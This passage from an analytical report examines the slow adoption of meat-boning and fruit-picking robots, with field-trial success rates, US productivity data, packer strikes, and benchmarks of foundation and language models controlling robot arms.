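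Mimeo did not try to maximise speed, so the pick rate is a poor guide to what the robot could do. The dropped pieces are more informative, because a robot that packs trays must pick up the same slippery meat and also arrange it neatly, which Mimeo's robot did not attempt. Packaged meat is much easier to handle. *Robotics for meat processing* described work on a robot that packs bagged lamb cuts as early as 1999, and Bredar (2025), in *The future of AI and automation at the meat plant*, lists packaging and case packing among the jobs plants now give to robots.

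### First machines and what followed

Between 1988 and 1991, a European project developed robots to cut up pork carcasses, and a plant installed the first full commercial system in 2003. This lag of about twelve years was the same as for Lely's milking robot. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project's research suggested that robots could process up to 450 carcasses an hour. Khodabandehloo's calculations for the commercial system use 180.

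Australia's sheep-boning machines show that a machine can work and still not be widely adopted. Public funding began in 1989, and a plant installed the first machine in 1997. A worker with the leg-boning machine could bone 420 legs an hour, compared with 240 by hand. Plants that bought machines improved their productivity by about 10%. But the makers sold only 13, the last of them in Australia in 2002. The gain across the industry was about 1%, against a target of 20%.

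CSIRO attributes the halt mainly to a rise in sheep prices, from A$10–20 a head to A$30–50. Plants had wanted speed when sheep were cheap, but at the higher prices some slowed their boning teams to get more meat off each carcass. Plants also boned fewer sheep and lambs, down from about 11 million a year to under 8 million. A logistic curve fitted to the first few sales would have missed the halt, because higher sheep prices lowered the ceiling on sales.

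Research on automating the boning of beef forequarters began in the late 1980s. In 2026, Australian work to adapt Mayekawa's equipment to lamb and beef legs had reached prototype trials, with more than 20 processors taking part, according to AMPC's *Leg deboning automation moves ahead*. Automated beef boning has therefore been in development for nearly forty years, more than three times as long as milking robots were.

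### Output and hours in American plants

The United States has no count of meat robots comparable to KOM's count of Dutch milking robots, but official statistics show how much labour the plants use. Output per hour in slaughtering and processing, including poultry, was 86.9 in 1987 on an index where 2017 is 100, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing*. It was about 101 in 2024, based on an output index of 106.4 from the bureau's *Real Sectoral Output for Manufacturing* and an hours index of 105.5 from its *Hours Worked for Manufacturing*. That is a gain of 16% in 37 years, or 0.4% a year. The 1987 figure comes from an earlier release, so revisions could change the result slightly.

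Hours worked have not fallen either. Workers in the industry put in 1,108 million hours in 2021 and 1,123 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2025 total is equivalent to about 540,000 full-time jobs.

If robots had taken over 10% of the work since 2017 and nothing else had changed, output per hour would have risen by 11%, but it rose by about 1%. This comparison understates automation a little, because plants also took on more work per animal. A meat scientist told Pellegrini that large plants increasingly make the small cuts that shops used to make themselves. The result also depends on the year, since output per hour was 8% above its 2017 level in 2022 before falling back. But even that increase is below 11%, so robots have probably not taken over a tenth of the work in American meat plants since 2017.

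### What the big packers promised

Tyson, one of the largest American meat companies, committed $1.3 billion to automating its plants, in 2023 according to Imbornone. Khodabandehloo's target price is $200,000 for a robot that replaces one worker on each of two shifts. At that price, $1.3 billion would buy 6,500 robots, enough to replace 13,000 workers, who do about 2.4% of the industry's hours. But no such robot was on sale for boning.

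Tyson's falling headcount is poor evidence of automation, because the company has since cut many jobs by closing plants. It announced the closure of its beef plant in Lexington, Nebraska, which employed 3,200 people, and ended one of two shifts in Amarillo, Texas. Closures of beef plants in Illinois and Utah followed in August 2026, eliminating another 3,200 jobs, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Tyson Foods shutters beef plants in Illinois and Utah, eliminating 3,200 jobs* (2026). The site, which campaigns against the company's layoffs, counts more than 10,000 jobs lost at Tyson since 2023. The main reason for the earlier beef closures was a shortage of cattle, as drought had reduced the American herd to its smallest size in 75 years.

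JBS, the world's largest meat company, bought control of Scott in about 2015 in a deal valued at $41 million. Business Insider's *The world's biggest meat producer is planning to test out robot butchers* reported that JBS planned to test the robots in its American lamb plants. JBS has since hosted the Brooklyn striploin trial and Mimeo's early tests of possible uses for remote control, but neither has produced a machine that bones beef.

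Cargill's CarVe system uses AI and cameras, but no robot, to show workers on the cutting line how much meat they are leaving on the bone, so they can correct their technique immediately. A Cargill executive says in Bredar (2026), *Meat and poultry processors leverage technology and strategic design*, that early trials raised yields by up to 0.5%. Here cognitive automation improves manual work, so boning robots will have to compete with workers who cut better than today's.

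### The Greeley strike

About 3,800 workers at JBS's beef plant in Greeley, Colorado, went on strike on 16 March 2026. Their union called it the first walkout at an American beef slaughterhouse in four decades, according to the Associated Press' *A raw deal* (2026). The strike ended on 4 April, when JBS agreed to resume negotiations, Fortune (2026) reported. A strike could speed up automation by raising wages or making the owner less willing to depend on workers who can walk out.

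The raises in the new contract only slightly increase what a robot is worth to JBS. Base pay rose by 70 cents an hour immediately and will rise by another 40 cents in both July 2026 and July 2027, according to ArcaMax. Together, the raises add $3,120 a year for someone working 2,080 hours. A robot that replaces one worker on each of two shifts and has to pay for itself in two years is therefore worth about $12,500 more to JBS, or 6% of the $200,000 target price. The contract also eliminated a company pension, which may offset part of the increase.

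Robots protect a plant against strikes only if they can do enough work to keep it running. A scribing system like Kilcoy's would not have helped JBS much in March, because people still have to bone a scribed side of beef. JBS had controlled a robot maker for about ten years, so it was better placed than its rivals to respond with machines. However, the terms it announced were about pay, bonuses and the pension. It may still invest in robots later.

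Cargill had a longer dispute at its beef plant in Fort Morgan, also in Colorado. Slaughter stopped in April, and about 1,700 workers went without pay until they voted to end the dispute in August (Polansek, *Cargill workers vote to end dispute that idled US beef plant*, 2026). Cargill had locked them out for 89 days (Chuang, *Fort Morgan meatpackers vote "yes" on Cargill contract*, 2026). With so few cattle available, an idle plant probably costs a packer less than usual, which reduces the incentive to automate. Beef packers also had no boning machine to buy in 2026, whereas tomato growers facing a labour shock in 1964 could buy a harvester that was already on sale.

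### Why a factory floor was not enough

Robots suit factories where each part arrives in a known place and shape. Car plants achieve this by ordering identical parts, but a meat plant can control only where the carcass hangs, and at Bordertown the hooks made even that unreliable. Milking robots also work with animals that vary, but they can try again if they fail to attach the cups, whereas a meat-cutting robot can't undo a bad cut.

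Line speed makes automation harder, especially in the United States. A typical beef operation there breaks up 800 sides an hour, or one every 4.5 seconds. Each side needs several cuts, so the operation would need several robot stations and a new handling system, which Khodabandehloo said nobody had yet designed. A dairy farmer can start with one robot and keep the old parlour for the other cows, but if a robot in the middle of a packing line fails, everyone after it may have to stop. The robot also has to fit into roughly the space where a person stands now, unless the owner is willing to rebuild a working plant.

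Better AI should help with some of this. In the Brooklyn trial, a neural network located the cut more accurately than older image software, and the scribing system at Kilcoy can handle sides of very different sizes. Mechanical limits are harder to remove. Starling points out that X-raying both sides of each lamb at Bordertown would not have solved the problem of lopsided ribs, because the cutter could not have followed them without extra components, which Scott had left out to keep the price down.

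## Field tests of picking robots

Unlike a robot that cuts meat, a picking robot can often try again if it misses a fruit, but it can't undo a bruise. Researchers have tested picking robots on crops for about forty years, and the trials show where picks go wrong and how fast the machines are improving. The results are easy to misread because trials define success differently.

### One pick, step by step

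A selective harvesting robot goes through six steps, and each has its typical failure:

1. Cameras find the fruit. Leaves, branches and other fruit often hide it. Stavros Vougioukas, who develops harvesting robots, told UC Davis that this is the greatest challenge, because a robot can't pick what it can't see, while human pickers move around to look.
2. Software judges whether the fruit is ripe. A mistake leaves ripe fruit behind or picks it too early, and the standard itself can change. Dutch growers pick a sweet pepper in March only if more than 80% of it has coloured, but from May 50% is enough.
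3. The arm moves to the fruit, past leaves, wires and branches. In the orchard tests described in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), the arm sometimes hit a solid obstacle or knocked a neighbouring fruit off the vine.
4. The gripper takes hold. A suction cup can't form a seal if a leaf lies between it and the fruit.
5. The robot twists, pulls or cuts the fruit off. If the kiwifruit robot aimed too high, it failed to break the stem, and if it aimed too low, it hit the fruit.
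6. The arm carries the fruit to a box and lets go. A branch can knock the fruit loose on the way.

A pick's success rate is the product of the success rates of its steps. Five steps at 95% each give 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and a sixth lowers it to 74%. To pick 95% of the fruit in six steps, a robot has to succeed more than 99% of the time at each.

*Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting* (2026) reports a test in a lettuce greenhouse. The robot tried to harvest 144 plants that its cameras had located. It reached 136, cut 124, kept hold of 111 and got 108 into the basket, for an overall success rate of 75%. Perfect reaching would have raised the success rate only to about 79%, while perfect cutting and holding would have raised it to 92%.

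### The baseline in 2014

Research groups described fifty complete harvesting robots between 1982 and 2012, and none had reached the market by 2014. Many of the groups published only some of their results:

| Measure | Average | Range | Robots with a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit located | 85% | 59–100% | 19 |
| Located fruit picked | 75% | 42–93% | 20 |
| All ripe fruit picked | 66% | 40–86% | 11 |
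| Fruit damaged | 5% | 0–13% | 10 |
| Seconds per pick | 33 | 1–227 | 28 |

Over those three decades, only the share of located fruit that the robots picked showed any upward trend. The early robots had a median cycle time of about 14 seconds. Their average was 33 seconds because three of them took more than two minutes per pick.

Recent trials mostly report success per attempt, which excludes fruit that the cameras miss. The right comparison is therefore the 75% in the table rather than the 66%.

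### Apples

The largest recent trial comes from Michigan State University. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in two commercial Washington orchards in October 2025. The growers had trained their trees into narrow shapes, a flat "fruiting wall" at one site and a tall spindle at the other. A tractor pulled the robot from tree to tree and an operator adjusted its position. Two arms, one above the other, then sucked apples onto silicone cups and twisted them off.

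The robot succeeded in 80.0% of its 1,738 attempts, with little difference between the two tree shapes. Each arm took 7.5 seconds per attempt. The group's first robot succeeded 52.1% of the time in a 2022 paper, and a later one succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time, depending on how complex the trees were. The version before the current one, described in *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025), picked about 80% of the apples it attempted, including any that took several tries. The newest robot's rate is per attempt, so it has improved more than the difference between the two percentages.

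The robot still leaves many apples on the tree. In test images from Michigan, its detection software found 81% of the apples that people had marked. If it did as well in Washington, it picked about 0.81 × 0.80 = 65% of the visible apples on its first pass, close to the 66% average for the early robots. The true share could be higher, because the robot takes new pictures as it works and can retry, or lower, because people can't mark apples that leaves hide completely.

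Zhu and colleagues report bruise rates of 2.4% to 4.9% in their summary, but punctures and lost stems were more common. After a month in cold storage, 12–19% of the robot-picked apples had punctures, compared with 6.5% of those picked by hand, and about a third of the robot-picked apples had lost their stems. The arms did less damage at the faster of two speeds, which suggests that the samples, fewer than 200 apples per speed, were too small to measure the effect of speed.

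### Strawberries, peppers and greenhouse crops

*HarvestFlex* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a strawberry robot in a commercial greenhouse in Beijing, where the plants grow on raised tabletops. It compared conventional software, which uses separate programs for vision, planning and control, to robot foundation models, which are pretrained on broad data and then adapted to a task.

Two cherry tomato trials tested different ways of detaching the fruit. In *Force Sensor-Based Picking Pattern Analysis and Two-Jaw Gripper Design* (2026), a robot in an Abu Dhabi greenhouse gripped, twisted and pulled each tomato. *Optimization of a bionic end-effector for automated cherry tomato harvesting* compared plain pulling with a combined motion, which took about two seconds longer but cut plant damage from 17% to 3%.

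The robot in *CLASP* (2026) picked clusters of blueberries outdoors. *Design and Testing of an Integrated Robot for Harvesting, Stipe-Cutting, and Grading* covers button mushrooms, which grow on indoor racks.

Robots have done worse with sweet peppers. *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026) describes a robot that succeeded 92% of the time in simulation. It picked 30 of 47 real peppers hung from artificial plants, which is 64%, although the paper gives 61%.

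| Crop and setting | Attempts | Success per attempt | Seconds per pick | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, two orchards | 1,738 | 80% | 7.5 per arm | 2.4–4.9% bruised, 12–19% punctured |
| Strawberries, greenhouse, conventional software | 50 | 89% | 8.3 | 3.8%, weighted by severity |
| Strawberries, greenhouse, best foundation model | 50 | 74% | 32.6 | 4.1%, weighted by severity |
| Cherry tomatoes, Abu Dhabi greenhouse | 50 | 85% | 8.4 | 2% of fruit |
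| Cherry tomatoes, combined motion | 100 | 91% | 14.4 | 3% of plants |
| Lettuce, greenhouse | 144 | 75% | – | – |
| Blueberry clusters, field | 25 | 92% | – | – |
| Mushrooms, indoor racks | – | 95% | – | 1.6% |
| Sweet peppers, artificial plants | 47 | 64% | 69 | – |

The success rates from the small trials are imprecise. The blueberry trial had 23 successes in 25 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 75% to 98%, whereas the apple result has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

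The damage figures are even harder to compare. Zhao and colleagues scored each berry from 0 to 5 and averaged the scores as a fraction of the maximum, so a result of 4.1% could mean that 4% of the berries were ruined or that 20% had slight marks. Some damage also appears late, and an inspection on the day of picking can miss much of it. In the cherry tomato trial with plain pulling, 20% of the fruit had changed texture after three days and 35% after seven.

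### The effect of tidy plants

How the grower prepares the crop can matter more than the robot. SWEEPER, a European sweet pepper robot from the late 2010s, handled 262 fruits during four weeks in a commercial greenhouse, according to *Development of a sweet pepper harvesting robot*. It picked 61% of the peppers under the crop conditions that suited it best and 18% under the conditions growers then used. Many of the early trials also simplified the crop first, for example by removing leaves, so their averages overstate how well the robots would perform in a normal crop.

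Growers can make some of these changes permanently, as with fruiting-wall trees. Other changes take labour every season, so when a crew strips leaves before a trial, some of the work has moved to other people. Washington State University is trying to avoid this labour in strawberries with a small blower that parts the leaves just before the robot picks, according to its *Automating the harvest*.

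### Estimating success before the pick

Takuya Fujinaga of Osaka Metropolitan University programmed a tomato-picking robot to estimate how easy each fruit will be to harvest and to choose its direction of approach, based on the tomato, the stems and anything in the way. According to the university announcement quoted in Slashdot's *RoboCrop*, the robot picked 81% of the tomatoes, about a quarter of those from a different side after a first attempt failed. It therefore picked about 61% of the tomatoes on the first try.

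A robot could use the same kind of estimate to decide which fruit to skip, as Zhu and colleagues suggest for apples. Skipping fruit saves time but makes success per attempt a worse measure of how much of the crop the robot picks. Suppose a robot tries 80 out of 100 ripe apples and picks 64, a success rate of 80%. If it skips the 20 hardest of those 80, of which it would have picked eight, it picks 56 out of 60. Its success rate rises to 93%, while its share of the ripe crop falls from 64% to 56%.

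Robots can also stop a failing pick early. In *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026), a camera monitors the berry in the gripper, and the arm abandons the pick if the berry slips. This shortens the cycle from 10.8 to 6.5 seconds, but only for berries that slip. If one berry in five slips and the robot detects 89% of the slips, the average cycle gets only about 7% shorter.

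### Robot foundation models on crops

Zhao and colleagues adapted three foundation models with 3.7 hours of recordings of a person steering the robot through a virtual-reality headset. The best model, π0.5, picked 74% of the strawberries, compared with 89% for the conventional software, and took four times as long per berry. It usually found the berries, and most failures happened while it was gripping or detaching them. Its success rate was 30% after two passes through the training data and 74% after six, so more training might close part of the gap. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, the model picked only 42%.

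The model behaved better than the conventional software in one respect, which was that it kept trying if a berry didn't come off. The conventional system often went on to "place" a berry it wasn't holding. Zhao and colleagues also argue that one developer can adapt a foundation model quickly, whereas a conventional system needs a team of specialists and a long time to develop. This could matter a great deal for small crops that can't support their own development team.

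*HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) shows why such models should not be judged by how well they reach. Four learned control systems, including the foundation model SmolVLA, reached 76–84% of the artificial fruit in a mock canopy but picked none. A system that was also given an explicit target fruit and picking point reached 92% and picked 88%, at 21.5 seconds each. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 attempts per system.

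The evidence from outdoor tests is older and weaker. In *Autonomous Robotic Pepper Harvesting* (2024), a robot trained on 300 human demonstrations, without a pretrained foundation model, picked 29% of the peppers at 32 seconds each. So far, learning from demonstrations has made picking software cheaper to develop, but robots trained this way do not yet pick better than robots running conventional software.

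### Kilograms per hour

A robot's output depends on its number of arms n, the cycle time T in seconds, the success rate p and the weight m of one fruit:

kilograms per hour = n × (3600/T) × p × m

For the Michigan State robot, with two arms and 200 g apples, this gives 2 × (3600/7.53) × 0.80 × 0.2, or about 150 kg an hour. It would fill a bin of 2,000 apples in about 2.6 hours, compared with 66 minutes for Abundant's machine. Real output would be lower because the formula leaves out time spent moving between trees and time one arm spends waiting for the other.

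If a hand picker fills six bins in an eight-hour day, or 300 kg an hour, the robot would pick half as much as one person, and it would take four arms to match a single picker. For strawberries of 20 g, the conventional system in Beijing would pick about 8 kg an hour and the best foundation model less than 2 kg, against perhaps 20 kg for a person. These human rates are assumptions, and real pickers vary widely. *CLASP* measured its blueberry gripper at 58% of the speed of hand picking, even though a person had first aligned the gripper with each cluster.

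The trial also casts doubt on the figure of three to four seconds per apple given for each arm of AgriDynamics' related machine. That is about half the cycle time that Zhu and colleagues measured in the orchards. It is close to the 3.65 seconds per attempt that both arms achieved together indoors, so the figure may be for a pair of arms. If so, AgriDynamics will need about twice as many arms to match Abundant's speed.

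Cycle times are falling. The Michigan State arms were 9% faster in the field than the previous version, and at that yearly rate cycle time would halve in about seven years. Indoors, the time per attempt for the two arms together fell by 31%, which would halve it in about two years. The field figure is the better guide, but one year's change is a weak basis for either projection.

### Which step limits the robots

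When greenhouse robots fail to pick a plant now, it is mostly after they have reached it. The lettuce robot failed on 8 plants before reaching them and on 28 afterwards. In 13 of the 17 failures with sweet peppers, the cutter narrowly missed the stem.

Hidden fruit is probably the bigger problem outdoors. The blueberry robot was limited by how well it could see and approach the clusters, not by its gripper, and the apple robot did worst where leaves covered most of the fruit. The success rate per attempt doesn't reflect this problem because it excludes fruit the robot never saw. If the cameras miss 30% of a crop, an arm that never fails can still pick at most 70%.

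Better AI should help more with hidden fruit than with gripping. Software can estimate the shape of an apple from its visible part, or move a camera to get a better view. It can't make a suction cup seal over a leaf, although it may learn to approach the apple from another side.

### What has changed since 2014

In the table of recent trials, the median success rate for real crops is about 87% per attempt, compared with an average of 75% for the early robots, so the failure rate has roughly halved. The median cycle time fell from about 14 seconds to about 8. Both comparisons are rough, since the crops differ and groups with poor results may not publish them.

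Progress varies by crop. Mushroom robots picked 57% in a 1994 trial and 76% in 2001, and now pick 95%. A strawberry robot in a Japanese greenhouse picked 41% of the ripe berries in 2010. FreshPlaza's *Robotic strawberry harvesting* describes a 2019 robot that had a success rate of 53.6% on a farm and took 7.5 seconds per berry. It failed mostly when the berries grew in clusters. One of its developers, Ya Xiong, also worked on the Beijing robot, which reached 89% at a similar speed.

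Apple-picking robots have improved much less. In 2008 a Belgian robot picked about 80% of the apples at 9 seconds each and damaged 30% of the stems. The Michigan State robot's results 17 years later were very similar, though the two robots picked from different trees and the Belgian group may have counted successes differently.

*Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting*, by Vougioukas, Karkee and colleagues, still describes success rates as moderate and lists speed, reliability and cost as the limits. Vougioukas told UC Davis that a robot costing a quarter of a million dollars doesn't pay if it picks only as fast as one or two people.

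### A whole season and the last fruit

Trials are too short to show whether a robot can work through a harvest. At 7.5 seconds per attempt, the 1,738 attempts to pick an apple add up to about two hours of picking with both arms, spread over four days. Zhu and colleagues also left out about a fifth of the roughly 250 trees they tested, because they were still calibrating the robot on those trees. Leaving them out is reasonable in research, but a grower also pays for the time spent on calibration.

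Few trials cover more than one or two varieties. *Edge-deployable greenhouse tomato cluster harvesting robot integrating YOLOv8n-BiFPN-WIoU and ROS-based autonomous control* describes tests on a single tomato variety. Dutch growers, by comparison, use about 25 kinds of pepper and replace them after about eight years. The quality of the picked fruit can vary a lot by variety. In Michigan, 98% of the EverCrisp apples that the Michigan State robot picked made the top grade, but only 85% of the Pink Lady apples did. Light also affects how much fruit a robot picks. Around 2001, an Italian robot picked 85% of oranges under cloud and 52% in low sun.

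The snack tomato robot from the Japanese company inaho has worked in a Dutch greenhouse over a longer period. HortiDaily's *Limited trial slots still available for harvest robot for snack tomatoes* reports that in 2025 the robot's harvest rate, apparently the share of ripe tomatoes it picked, rose from about 15% to over 45%, and that each robot picked 20 kg an hour without major breakdowns. The figures are inaho's own, but 45% in daily use is probably more realistic for a working greenhouse than the 81–91% in the short tomato trials. HortiDaily's *First Belgian grower starts working with snack tomato harvest robot* adds that the robots let each worker handle two more rows a day.

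Inaho doesn't want to go much higher for now. Its director says that once robots pick more than about half of the tomatoes, the rest take people longer to pick, because the robots have taken the easy ones. If robots pick a share h of the crop and the remaining fruit takes a fraction x longer per kilogram, the share of picking labour saved is

d = 1 − (1 − h)(1 + x)

Robots that pick 45% of the tomatoes (h = 45%) can save much less than 45% of the picking labour if the remaining tomatoes are harder to pick. Growers save 45% if each remaining tomato takes no longer to pick, 34% if it takes 20% longer, about 18% if it takes 50% longer, and nothing if it takes 82% longer.

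## Tests of general-purpose robots and of AI models that control them

The snack tomato robot in the Dutch greenhouse picks only snack tomatoes, so a grower who also wants to automate pepper picking needs another machine. If one AI model could control a general-purpose robot's gripper well enough to handle any crop, strawberries, apples and peppers would no longer each have a separate development lag. AI software has improved so quickly at writing and reasoning that researchers now connect it directly to robot arms. In tests so far, its skill at seeing, remembering and planning has carried over to physical work much better than its precision when the gripper touches something.

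### How a robot foundation model learns

Developers build a robot foundation model in two stages, the first of which is pretraining on broad data that has little to do with any particular job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI, describes several approaches to pretraining. Some developers start with a model that already links images to text and train it to also output arm movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model. Others start with a model that generates video, with simulations of many robot bodies, or with large collections of real manipulation recordings.

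The second stage is fine-tuning. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual method in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. A person steers the robot through a 10- to 30-second task hundreds of times, often by moving a second copy of its arms. Developers then train the model to imitate those movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that a pretrained model can already recognise a teapot and connect it with water, so the demonstrations mainly have to teach the movements.

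Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison in which a fine-tuned foundation model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. The comparison covered 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. In the Beijing strawberry greenhouse, however, the best foundation model lost to conventional software. Pretraining may therefore be the best way to build a learned controller, even if conventional software still picks fruit better.

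More training data also helps. The American company Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of data and raised its average success rate on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%, according to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese news report from August 2026. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, the robot did the same with a banana. Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already. A grower could therefore teach such a robot to pick a new fruit in seconds only if its earlier training had included something very similar.

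### Epoch AI's assessment in February 2026

Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks by the best robot they could find for each, excluding robots that follow a script or need a person to steer them.

| Category | Meaning | Handling tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | – |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | – |
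| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | – |
| Pilot deployment | Companies use robots in a few places | – | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Companies use robots commercially and profit from them | Picking varied items in warehouses | Working underwater |

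All three navigation tasks had reached real use, but only one of the eleven handling tasks had. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation requires less precision, because a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

Warehouse robots pick successfully more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, according to interviews with roboticists. Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Most of the recent crop robots in the previous section succeeded in 74% to 95% of attempts. Warehouse robots have an advantage because their owners can design the shelves, lighting and containers around them, which growers can do only partly.

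Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But in 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a worker would do 83% of what the worker does in an eight-hour shift, and one ten times slower would do 25%.

They consider transfer the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot doing a task it was trained on in a familiar place. One company's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, but napkins vary little. Robots from another company, Physical Intelligence, have folded unfamiliar clothes in an unfamiliar home, so some transfer is possible.

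Transfer was also weak in later tests. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark from September, the best of four robot models succeeded 53.9% of the time under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. The models almost never succeeded at tasks such as plugging in a charger or driving a screw. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that such models are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting position of objects than to lighting or background. In an orchard, every apple hangs in a different position and the camera moves with the vehicle, so the robot would face the harder kind of variation at every pick.

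### Project Fetch and the supervised arm

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, a robotic dog and asked them to make it fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and did it faster, than the team that had only the internet. Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

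Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, June 2026). Opus 4.7 completed five tasks in about 12 minutes, about 20 times as fast as the faster human team, which had taken 264 minutes. A researcher only plugged in a laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands.

The five tasks consisted of connecting to the sensors and writing programs for the robot, so they are better evidence of cognitive automation than of manipulation. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the push. People with a handheld controller learned to nudge the ball back to the starting point. Neither human team wrote a program that could do this, but a researcher with more robotics experience later did, so better models may solve this problem soon.

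*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, tested language models controlling a simulated arm on kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models had to choose each movement themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, even though the simulation paused while they computed the next move. Giving the best model a marker that it could move across the camera image to read distances raised its success rate on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%.

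The language models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, than when they controlled the robot directly. As supervisors, they could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. But every supervised system did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest of the models at direct control, but as a supervisor it did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode MolmoAct too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, Mythos Preview succeeded in a good share of the attempts. This suggests that language models are most useful as supervisors in unfamiliar situations, which are common on farms.

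### Newer models and the limits of precision

Results improved again in the autumn. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a real two-armed robot in 19 tabletop tasks. GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next controlled the robot through software tools, without being fine-tuned for it. π0.5, the best foundation model in the strawberry trial, had 10 hours of demonstrations for each task it was trained on.

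| Ability, scored out of 20 | π0.5, fine-tuned | Dream-1 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial understanding | 11.25 | 6.5 | 9 | 17 |
| New objects | 12.5 | 13.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Following instructions | 14 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 18 |
| New combinations of skills | 6 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Unseen tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Total out of 100 | 47.75 | 43.5 | 53.5 | 80.5 |

The comparison somewhat favours the language models, since they received depth measurements and the other two did not. Yuan and colleagues also designed the tasks and the tools. Still, the result is impressive for a model that was not built for robots. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) advertises Dream-1 for tasks it was never shown, but Dream-1 scored only 4 out of 20 on unseen tasks, and even Astra scored only 8.

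The same group also ran a test on 42 simulated tasks. On tasks that test memory, Astra succeeded in 81% of attempts, while Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the best dedicated robot model in the comparison, succeeded in 7%. On tasks that test precision, Astra succeeded in 21% and the Xiaomi model in 19%. Astra's general abilities thus helped it much more with memory than with precision. Its success rate on the precision tasks was only 4% with another team's control software, so better software could bring further gains without a better model.

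Progress in general AI has helped AI models control robots. The Qwen models before version 3.8 completed none of the simulated tasks, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next completed 25%. The older models made errors in roughly half to four-fifths of their geometry calculations, compared with 8% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its better coding therefore appears to have improved its control of robots.

*RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found lower success rates on 84 simulated tasks, which included flying drones and balancing robots. Astra completed 16 of them and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13. On the 41 tasks that depend on constrained contact, such as inserting a charger, Astra completed six and Opus 5.5 completed one. The robot often reached the right position without finishing the task. In one attempt, Kimi K3 knocked over the bottle it was supposed to pour from and spent the rest of its time trying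 to grasp it.

Astra is also slow and expensive. In simulated tests by Yuan and colleagues, it cost $21.29 per attempt at list prices, slightly more than the $20 that Abundant's investors wanted growers to pay for a bin of 2,000 apples. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next cost $1.09, still far too much for one apple. It would be cheaper to have the language model plan the work and a small, fast controller do the picking.

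The MIT researcher Phillip Isola argues in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026) that language models could spread robotic skill very quickly, because a software update could make any internet-connected robot more capable. He also says that robots controlled by language models are still far less capable than dedicated systems. His argument applies better to dairy farms, which already use tens of thousands of robotic arms, than to orchards, which have few arms to update.

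### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025 Holson, who works at Robust AI, challenged roboticists to make a robot do 15 household tasks. They ranged from opening a door with a round knob to using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. A robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took, and the entry had to be one uncut video at normal speed. He expected roboticists to need a month or two for the easiest tasks and a year or more for the hardest. In his original post, he estimated 3 to 10 years for the shirt. Within months a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, including spreading peanut butter and using a dog-poop bag.

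Holson also used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away, and he now says at least six. This is the best recent example of an expert underestimating robotic manipulation, and it gives anyone who expects farm robots to take decades a reason to be less confident.

A single video does not show that a robot is reliable. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate of Physical Intelligence's robots on these tasks at about 52%. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and its makers need only one success for a video. According to Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026), Stanford's AI Index found that robots failed at roughly 88% of household tasks.

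A winning video is a first working demonstration, so it marks the start of the development lag. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. That is 15 years, compared with 12 between the first automatic milking and Lely's Astronaut. He also warned that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

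### The shortage of robot data

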